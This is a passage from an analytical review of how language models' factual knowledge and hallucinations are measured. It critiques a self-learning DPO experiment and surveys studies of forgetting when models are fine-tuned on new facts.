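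In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its main score is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions falsely, which gives a hallucination rate of nearly 60%. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither is in the top three by main score. Third place has 64, so with so few false answers, their accuracy can be at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 thus gets at least 13 percentage points more questions right than either Gemini model, but it answers about 12% of the questions falsely, compared with at most 4% for each of them. If false answers were used to measure ignorance, Fable 5.2 would rank as the most ignorant of the three, even though it answers the most questions correctly.

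A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In the earlier standings, MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had the lowest, at 1%. Models of that size usually hold few facts, as the smallest Gemma model did in Calderon and colleagues' test.

Accuracy and hallucination rate also move separately between successive models from the same company. These comparisons use the earlier version of the test, whose scores aren't comparable with those from v1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, for example,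 false answers would have fallen from 46% of all questions to about 23%. With the hallucination rate still at 92%, they would have fallen only to about 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from guessing less often rather than from answering more questions correctly.

Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). False answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right answers rose by the same 1.8 percentage points, so the main score didn't change. Fable 5.1 seems to know less than Fable 5 if we count only false answers, and more if we count only right ones. But it may know about the same amount, because the figures would be the same if it had learned nothing new but had answered another 3.6% of the questions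 and got half of them right.

A company's reputation on this measure can also change quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly through accuracy. Anthropic's latest model leads on accuracy and guesses often.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of the total score in the firm's general ranking of models, and the hallucination rate contributes 5%. With these weights, the cautious model in the worked example would rank above the original, because it loses 2.4 points of accuracy but improves its hallucination rate by 57 points. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change in grading, though developers still face many tests that count only right answers.

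### When a false answer is good evidence

Ferdinan and colleagues can answer much of this because they limit their claim to simple questions. They grant that hallucinations have many causes, but argue that on simple questions, one of the main causes is that the model doesn't have the fact. Their example is asking who won the men's singles badminton at the 2024 Summer Olympics. A model that makes up a winner probably had no information about the event in its training.

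Simple questions strengthen the inference because they leave less room for mistakes in reasoning or misunderstandings of the question. If they reduce $e$ from 5% to 1%, the probability that the cautious model in the worked example lacks a fact it got wrong rises from 78% to 95%. For a cautious model that knows 95% of the facts, it rises from 22% to just 59%. The more a model knows, the lower its error rate on known facts must be for a false answer to be reliable evidence of ignorance.

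The badminton question is also unusually favourable because a model whose training ended before the event can't have stored the result, so $k$ is zero for that question and every false answer comes from ignorance. For older facts, a false answer to a simply worded question is weaker evidence of ignorance, since models can fail to recall stored facts even when the question is as simple as who founded a band.

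The reply also doesn't apply to all the questions in the experiments, which included "why" and "how" questions and the one about the invented "Bone of Contention" conflict. A false answer to that last question can't show that the model lacks a fact about the conflict, because the conflict never happened.

A false answer is the strongest evidence of ignorance when someone has checked it against the truth, the model keeps failing when the question is reworded, and the fact is obscure or too recent for the training text. If a model seldom refuses, such as the one with $a = 0.9$, and the correct answers are hard to guess, false answers are also a fair guide to how much it doesn't know. If a model often refuses, false answers can still identify particular gaps, but counting them will badly underestimate the total. Counting refusals as well would correct much of this, though the model knows some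 of the facts it declines to give.

Comparing a model before and after training also requires the share of right answers. Suppose false answers fall from 35.4% to 13.8%, as in the worked example. If the model has only become more cautious, its right answers fall slightly, from 60.6% to 58.2%. If it knows more of the facts and is as willing to guess as before, its right answers rise to 85%.

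## A self-learning run and what its numbers measure

Ferdinan and colleagues recorded correct answers as well as hallucination scores in their self-learning cycle. The instruction-tuned Mistral became much more consistent but only somewhat more correct. They still concluded that learning can enlarge the Known, because they define the Known by consistency alone.

### From 930 questions to training pairs

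Of the 930 questions in the Unknown, 922 were distinct. GPT-4o answered them, and the team checked its answers by hand. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper describes how they graded the first 100. A correct and relevant answer scored 1, a correct but incomplete one 0.5, and one with wrong information 0. The average was 0.91, so between 82 and 91 of the 100 answers scored 1.

GPT-4o then compared Mistral's original answers with its own. The team turned each question into a pair of answers, one for the model to prefer and one for it to avoid:

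| Case | Questions | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model did not know | 639 | GPT-4o's | Mistral's original |
| Model was unsure | 283 | Mistral's original | "-" |

The 283 unsure cases are a large error for a method meant to find missing facts. On 31% of the distinct questions, the model had already given an answer similar to the right one. But most of these answers were probably incomplete. GPT-4o graded the original answers to all 930 questions, giving half a point for a partly correct answer, and the average was only 0.19, or about 177 points in total. If all of those points came from the unsure cases, about 70 of the 283 answers were fully right and about 210 were partly right. Training on these pairs could not teach the model a new fact, since the preferred answer was the model's own and the alternative was a single hyphen.

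The team trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the pairs, making fewer than 90 updates in total. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In one version, they merged the adapter into the model permanently. In the other, they used a classifier to switch the adapter on or off for each prompt.

### Scores before and after

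After training, the team tested Mistral on the same 930 questions. GPT-4o gave each answer 1 if it captured the meaning of the reference answer, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 otherwise. The average of these grades is the judged correctness in the table:

| | Before | After, merged adapter | After, switchable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Judged correctness | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
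| Perplexity | 12.02 | 13.11 | 12.86 |

Subtracting the hallucination score from 1 gives a rough measure of how much a model's answers agree. For Mistral, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.70, and correctness from 0.19 to 0.30. Even if every correct answer after training was perfectly consistent, correct answers could account for at most 0.30 of the agreement, so at least 0.40 must come from consistent answers that received no credit. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.08 before training. By this measure, training mostly replaced varied wrong answers with repeated wrong ones.

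Ferdinan and colleagues looked for forgetting by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on 1,000 passages from the Simple English Wikipedia. A perplexity of 12 means the next token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely ones. Mistral's perplexity rose by 9% with the merged adapter and by 7% with the switchable one. They call these increases very low and conclude that catastrophic forgetting (a drastic loss of earlier knowledge) did not happen. But perplexity is not very sensitive to lost facts, because most tokens in an encyclopedia article don't depend on knowing any particular fact.

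### How training produces consistency

A model becomes consistent if training makes one answer much more probable than the others, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose a website gives the invented poet's birthday as 12 May instead of 9 October, and someone trains the model on it until it gives 12 May every time. The hallucination score would fall from 0.654 to nearly 0, and the birthday would move into the Known. But the model would no longer give the right date, which it gave in three answers out of ten before the training.

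The training method makes this more likely. The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. For a question with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss depends only on the difference between $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$, so making the rejected answer a hundred times less probable reduces it by the same amount as making the preferred answer a hundred times more probable. In the 639 cases where the answer was outside Mistral's knowledge, training could reduce the loss by making Mistral's old answer less probable, without teaching it GPT-4o's. Mistral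 might then give a third answer that was also wrong.

In the 283 unsure cases, the model could reduce the loss by giving its own original answer more often, which directly lowers the hallucination score. But these cases can't explain the whole change. If they started at the average score and all fell to zero while the other questions stayed the same, the overall average would still be about 0.51, so the answers to many of the other questions must also have become more consistent.

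Preference training may also make models more certain in general. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base version of Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors and the tuned version made 1,366, while accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%. They also limited how far DPO could widen the gap between the leading token and its rivals. In Mistral-7B, this produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, which is good evidence that the widening gap causes some of these errors.

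Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that the tuned models had answered confidently but wrongly, and for 68.4% of these errors the models gave the same answer every time. They also tested semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies. Given a right answer and a wrong one, it identified the wrong one 78% of the time in base models but only 51% of the time in tuned ones, where guessing would give 50%. These figures cover complete commercial training pipelines, which change a model far more than 90 updates to an adapter do. But if preference training weakens the link between consistency and truth, a hallucination score of 0.30 doesn't mean the same thing after training as before.

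### Questions chosen for their high scores

The team trained and tested Mistral on the questions with the highest scores, and some of those scores were high partly by chance. Scoring the same questions again would give a lower average even without training, an effect called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* points out that medical researchers face the same problem when they admit to a study only patients whose symptom scores exceed a threshold.

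To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are 3,000 questions in three equal groups. Their long-run scores, which the test would give with a very large number of samples, are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Each real test uses ten samples, every sample either contradicts the main answer or doesn't, and a question counts as unknown if its score is at least 0.5. Nobody trains the model between the first test and the second:

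| Long-run score | Questions | Unknown on first test | Their average, first test | Their average, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 33 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 367 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 994 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All | 3,000 | 1,394 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The average falls by 0.05, mostly because of questions whose true scores were just below the threshold. That is about an eighth of the drop in Mistral's score, so regression to the mean can't explain most of the result. Its effect in the actual run may well be smaller, because the entailment model often gives probabilities between 0 and 1, which makes the scores less noisy than in this example.

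The problem disappears if the baseline comes from fresh samples drawn after the questions have been chosen. For clinical trials, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests assessing patients repeatedly before treatment. Ferdinan and colleagues describe their baseline only as the values before self-learning, without saying whether they measured it again.

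Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for a smaller run in an earlier version of the paper. In that run, the preference-trained Mistral wrote 100 questions, and 49 fell in the Unknown. The team trained it for ten epochs on the top search result for each, and the average score on those 49 questions fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Chance alone could have produced a similar fall. If all 100 questions had a long-run score of 0.45, about 50 would fall in the Unknown on the first test, with an average of 0.58. On a second test, those 50 would average 0.45 without any training. Real questions would not all have the same long-run score, but a fall of 0.11 among questions so close to the threshold is weak evidence of learning. The earlier version still stated its conclusion in almost the same words as the later one, and gave no measure of correctness for this run.

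### The 2,070 questions left out

Ferdinan and colleagues did not report new scores for the 2,070 questions that started in the Known. In the invented example, 270 questions would move from unknown to known between the first test and the second, and another 270 would move the other way, so the number of known questions would stay the same. Retesting only the unknown questions would show the 270 gains and none of the losses.

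Training could also have moved some of the 2,070 questions into the Unknown. The switchable adapter should limit this damage, because the original parameters remain available when the adapter is off. The extent of this protection depends on how well the classifier recognises the questions that the original model answers better.

### Testing on the training questions

After training, GPT-4o graded the model against reference answers it had already seen. In the 639 cases the model did not know, the preferred answer in the training pair was also the reference answer, so a model that had memorised the pairs would have scored close to 1 on those questions. Mistral's average of 0.30 over the whole set suggests it had learned few of these answers. Ferdinan and colleagues suggest it might need more epochs.

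A right answer to a training question also doesn't show that the model can use the fact elsewhere. The model may answer correctly only when the question is worded as it was in training, just as a model can name the magazine that Ada Verrin founded but not the founder of *Saltmarsh*. A right answer doesn't show that the model lacked the fact before training either, since training might have improved its recall of something it had already stored.

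The team also didn't run a comparison in which they trained the same model in the same way but without the new facts, for example by attaching GPT-4o's answers to the wrong questions. If the hallucination score had fallen just as far in that run, the drop would not have come from learning facts.

One of their own tests is a partial substitute. They graded the model on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, to see whether it had lost unrelated abilities. Judged correctness rose from 0.28 to 0.31 with the merged adapter and to 0.32 with the switchable one. The training pairs had little to do with those instructions, so the model probably improved in some general way, perhaps by writing more like GPT-4o, which was also the judge. If it improved by the same amount on the 930 questions, that would account for three or four of the 11 points that Mistral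 gained there.

### The case for the result

The rest of the 11-point gain is the best evidence that the loop taught the model something. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it, because the main answer comes from greedy decoding, and an untrained model would have given the same answer on a second test and received about the same grade. The full gain comes to about 102 points over the 930 questions, or an average of 0.16 points per question if all of it came from the 639 questions with new answers. A gain that modest is plausible after three passes through the data. ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, also rose from 0.36 to 0.42.

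The conclusion about the Known is also partly true by definition. Each of the 930 questions started with a score of at least 0.5, so if more than 60% of them had stayed at or above 0.5, the average afterwards would have been above 0.30. At least 40% of them, or about 370, must therefore have moved into the Known. The Known could have shrunk overall only if more than 370 of the other 2,070 questions, or about 18%, had moved out. That would be a lot for so little training, but nobody checked how many did.

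Ferdinan and colleagues conclude cautiously that the lower score "proves the possibility of self-learning to increase the Known regions". The limitations they list are that they ran one cycle, worked only in English and assumed that a model's consistent answers tend to be true. Their run counts against that last assumption, because Mistral's hallucination score fell by 0.43 while its judged correctness rose by only 0.11. The experiment supports their conclusion reasonably well if the Known means the questions a model answers consistently. If it means the facts a model has, only Mistral's gain in correctness supports the conclusion, and the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from new facts.

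### A follow-up with held-out questions

A later experiment, *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024), fixed several of these problems. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 5,780 questions about 1,000 Wikipedia articles on ten subjects. They trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). After an initial round of fine-tuning, mostly on the models' own answers, they applied DPO. The preferred answer to each question was one the model wrote when given the source passage, and the rejected answer was one it wrote without the passage.

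They also changed their test for what a model knows. A question counted as unknown if the answers written without the passage contradicted the one written with it. If a model repeats the same false answer every time, this test should count the question as unknown, while Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko's score would count it as Known.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 200 questions about 100 other articles. It then compared each model's answers with those of the same model before DPO, using the source article to judge which was more truthful. It judged every pair twice, and the team recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. They also trained models without any passages. In those runs, the preferred answer was the most consistent of the model's own samples and the rejected answer was the least consistent:

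| Model | With passage: won / lost | Without passage: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 54% / 16% | 35.2% / 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% / 9.9% | 25.4% / 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.9% / 12% | 27.5% / 28.5% |

The runs without passages come close to testing training for consistency alone. This training helped the smallest model somewhat, but for the two larger ones, wins and losses were so nearly equal that the difference could easily be chance. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a larger model's answers vary less, so DPO has less contrast to learn from. Training with the passages clearly helped all three models.

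But the models can't have learned most of the answers to the 200 test questions during training, because those questions came from articles that the training didn't use. The models probably improved by recalling stored facts better, guessing better or making fewer doubtful claims. The test results therefore show that the benefit wasn't limited to memorised answers, but not that the models gained new facts. Testing the models on reworded training questions would have checked more directly whether they gained new facts.

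Yeo and colleagues also compared training on only the unknown questions with training on all the questions. They retested 200 questions that a model had known at the start. After training on only the unknown questions, the model's new answers lost to its original ones less often than after training on everything. Across five general benchmarks, it scored about the same as before DPO, while the model trained on everything scored 1.5 to 2.2 points lower. On the held-out questions, filtering helped the two smaller models, but the largest did better without it until the team raised the threshold for counting a question as unknown. They used those same 200 questions to choose which thresholds to compare, so the benefit of the higher threshold may be overstated. Like the original experiment, theirs stopped after one cycle.

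### Loops without outside answers

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) helps to explain why training for consistency did so little for the larger Llama models. It analyses reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Such training collapses the model onto whichever answer was most common at the start. Developers can add a term that keeps the probability spread over many answers, which can stop the right one from disappearing. But if this term treats all answers alike, it doesn't change their order of probability, so a wrong answer that starts as the most probable remains so.

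*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result for reasoning. It tested models that trained on their own solutions without outside help. The models' first attempts became more accurate, but the share of problems they could solve at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. Most of them also scored 8–13% lower than models trained with the correct answers, although one method nearly closed that gap with a 12-billion-parameter model.

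Some researchers want to train models without outside answers because none exist for the newest discoveries. *Autolearn* (2026) proposes that a model pick out text that surprises it, check the content with tests it generates, and train more strongly on what passes. Those tests measure whether new content fits what the model has already learned, so a plausible falsehood could pass as easily as a surprising truth.

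Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko's loop consults an outside source, so it can in principle correct a wrong answer that the model tends to give. In their experiment, this was possible for the 639 questions where GPT-4o supplied the preferred answer. For the other 283, training could only make Mistral more likely to give its original answers, including the parts that were wrong.

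## What learning new facts does to old ones

Several teams, unlike Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko, have retested a model on old facts after training it on new ones. In most of their experiments, the model learns many of the new facts and loses some that it used to answer correctly. The size of the loss depends heavily on the training method, and some recent methods cause far less loss than ordinary fine-tuning.

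### Slow to learn, then harmful

In an influential early study, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of facts that the model did not know under their four-grade SliCK scheme. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels, but none of the facts in the training set. The model had to answer them from what it already knew, so a fall in accuracy meant that it was making new errors on facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

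The model took much longer to learn unknown facts than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5–10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the unknown examples scored almost the same, so they had not yet done any harm. Learning them then lowered accuracy. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned the whole training set. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%.

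In the run with only unknown facts, accuracy fell even on the facts the model had known best, from 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions at the peak to 55.8% at the end, a loss of about 980 correct answers. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions rose from 6.5% to 12.2%, a gain of only about 106.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results of all their runs:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

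Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown example lowered the score about as much as learning a known one raised it. The line fits well overall but overestimates the score in the worst case, when the model has learned only unknown facts. It predicts 28.6%, but the actual score was 25.8%.

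The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Each unknown example had less than half as large an effect on these questions as on the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support. Consistent with this, when they replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions that the model still answered did not fall late in training.

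### 8,000 new facts and a comparison run

Kaplan and colleagues redesigned the experiment in 2026 to separate gains from losses more cleanly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work, and a work's country of origin. They then tested the model on held-out HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds. In a comparison run, they trained the same model on known facts only.

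They use "hallucination" in a special sense, for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which amounts to forgetting. They don't count false answers about things the model never knew.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Both, updating only the feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
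| Both, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

In the standard run, held-out accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the format of the questions. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the unknown facts and levelled off once it had learned them. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a loss of about 15 percentage points, measured from that peak. The loss is 17.8 points when measured against the comparison run, which shows how the model would have done without the new facts.

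The gain is less certain than the loss, because the 94.6% comes from asking the training questions again in the same wording.

Facts that the model only half knew were more easily lost. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% in the standard run, compared with 60% in the comparison run. Unexpectedly, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell more in the comparison run, where the model learned nothing new. It started at 15–17% and ended at 4–5% in that run, compared with about 14% in the standard run. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only well-known facts may make weakly stored ones harder to reach. If so, the boundary can move even when a model trains only on what it already knows.

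Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost less. They ended at 85–86% on the held-out facts, compared with 95–97% in their comparison runs.

### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The first, which Gekhman and colleagues suspected, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, because training rewards it for doing so. The second is limited capacity, where new facts push out old ones because the model is running out of room. The third is interference. If the model represents two names in similar ways, changing what it stores under one also changes what it retrieves for the other.

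To separate these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both versions, with up to a million places. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real held-out facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points, regardless of the number of places.

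They also made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each type:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real facts |
|---|---|---|
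| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because the model had to store just as many countries in each version. The model was also probably far from its capacity. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million choices take under eight million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters.

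The evidence against the habit explanation is weaker. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it could learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it treats real places. The intermediate names have the same problem, because the less a name looks like a real one, the more easily the model can treat it separately. The model's internal representations provide better evidence for interference. As the model learned name-like places, its representations of real held-out places drifted by about 11%. With identifiers, the drift stopped at about 5%, the amount caused by learning the question format.

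A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose that the network stores each fact by linking a vector $k$ for the subject to a vector $u$ for the answer. Learning that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a_j$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The first part determines which answers gain. The second determines which old facts are affected. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. The model forgets Milan's country when some other country overtakes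 Italy, so facts with a small lead should go first, as the MaybeKnown facts did. The formula gets the order of the four types of name right, but Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that it predicts the size of the losses.

Zucchet and colleagues found similar damage in their small models trained on invented biographies. After a model had learned about one group of people, they trained it on a new group. Its performance on the old group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one, and a larger new group made the collapse worse. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the model could probably still look up names. A tiny network with no attention layers reproduced the main results, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores its associations. The runs in which Kaplan and colleagues updated only some of the layers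 also suggest this.

In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, small models lost old facts before they learned new ones, while Kaplan and colleagues saw the two happen together. One likely reason for the difference is that the small models began with confident false predictions about the new people and needed many steps to unlearn them. The new people also had the same kinds of names and attributes as the old ones, so interference was probably close to its maximum.

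Neither team established whether the lost facts had disappeared from the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall while leaving the fact in place. A passage test after training could help settle this.

### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy called the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

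$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's on the same training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The method doesn't require listing the facts to protect, which is useful because nobody has a complete list.

The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. Its held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak instead of 15, and 5 points below the comparison run instead of 17.8. A smaller $\lambda$ allowed more forgetting, and a larger one slowed the learning of new facts.

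Restricting changes to the parameters worked much less well. LoRA, the small add-on that Ferdinan and colleagues used, reached at most 83.4% held-out accuracy, and penalizing changes to the parameters that seemed most important for known facts gave 82.6%. According to the interference account, these methods limit how far the parameters move without regard to which facts the movement affects. Self-distillation acts on the model's answers, mainly the plausible ones. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens cut the accuracy loss from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

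Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.1% to 79.5% with standard training and rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so the drop amounts to six questions. The experiment suggests that self-distillation does no harm in ordinary instruction tuning, but it provides little evidence of how much forgetting such training causes.

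### Weighing the gains against the losses

Whether the known region grows overall depends on how many old facts are at risk. In the standard run, the model learned 94.6% of 8,000 unknown facts, or 7,568. If it also lost 17.8% of the similar facts it already knew, gains and losses would balance at

$$\frac{7{,}568}{0.178} \approx 42{,}500$$

known facts exposed to the damage. With self-distillation the model gained 7,472 facts and lost 5%, so the balance point would be about 149,000. The table shows the net change for three possible numbers of exposed facts:

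| Known facts exposed | Standard training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | +4,008 | +6,472 |
| 42,500 | about 0 | +5,347 |
| 100,000 | −10,232 | +2,472 |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that every exposed fact is as vulnerable as the held-out ones, although half-known facts are more vulnerable and facts about dissimilar things should be less so. It counts new facts as fully learned even though the model may recall them in only one wording, and it weights all facts equally, so the country a village is in counts as much as the capital of France. Both rates also come from a single small model trained on a fixed number of new facts. The number of exposed facts is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on how many of a model's facts are similar enough to the new ones to be affected.

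Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, counted both the facts that rose in grade after training and those that fell. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, sometimes adding paraphrases or known facts. They then regraded the model on all 21,036 questions in their collection, using a simplified version of SliCK. More facts fell than rose in 28 of the 30 set-ups. The two exceptions both combined 3,000 unknown facts with known ones.

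| Unknown facts trained on, with nothing added | Rose in grade | Fell in grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

The test questions include the training questions, so in the last row the 3,000 trained facts alone could account for about 14 of the 22.2 points. The first row is more surprising, because ten facts can hardly have displaced thousands. Much of that loss seems to come from the model giving the same few answers to many questions. After some of the ten-fact runs, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. A fairly high learning rate probably contributed.

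The model also declined 15% of the questions before training and almost none after most of the runs, so some of the facts that rose in grade were ones it could already answer. In a smaller set of tests on Mistral-7B, training on a single unknown fact, with paraphrases or known facts added, produced more gains than losses (15.9% against 10.6% in one case). One fact can't have taught the model all the others, so most of that gain must also come from a change in how it answers.

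The model sometimes answered old questions with answers it had newly learned for other questions. In one run with 500 unknown facts, this accounted for 23% of the facts that dropped from the top grade to the bottom. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from earlier research, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

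### Training on rewritten text

Fine-tuning on one question and answer per fact is a poor way to add facts, and several newer methods start from documents instead. Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new text. Training on the same document repeatedly doesn't help much, so researchers first have a model rewrite it in many forms.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, asked a model to propose its own ways of studying each document, such as drawing up a timeline or linking a fact to something familiar, and then to write training text accordingly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions, with 10% general text mixed in to protect its other abilities. Each method of rewriting produced about 4 billion words:

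| Training text | Questions right |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

Active Reading did about as well as giving the untrained model the pages in its prompt, which scored 65.9%. The test questions came from SimpleQA and not from the training text, so the model could recall the new facts in at least one wording it hadn't trained on. The generated questions contained the tested answers slightly more often than the Active Reading text did, so Active Reading's advantage doesn't come from covering more of the answers. It more likely comes from more varied text. But Active Reading used 4 billion words, more than a million for each test question.

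The gains shrank when the model had more to learn. Adding 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia pages substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions. Some errors look like interference between similar facts. Asked who won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A higher learning rate combined with much more general text restored accuracy, though Lin and colleagues could not explain why general text helps a model learn specific facts.

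They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, training on equal amounts of rewritten and general text, 8 trillion tokens in total. Accuracy on the whole of SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. Even if all the correct answers were to the 3,449 questions in the smaller experiment, the model would have answered only about 29% of those correctly, compared with 66.3% when it trained only on their pages. But its recall of older facts did not decline overall. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. Both sets draw partly on facts that Wikipedia covers, so gains on those facts may hide some losses, but the model clearly answered more questions correctly in total. This is good evidence that training can enlarge the known region, though it took far more training than ordinary fine-tuning.

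The order of the training text can matter too. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models stored more facts by the end if they were trained first on a subset of the people and on the rest later. Repeated training on the same people helped the models develop the mechanism for looking up names sooner, which they could then use for everyone else.

### Models that write their own training data

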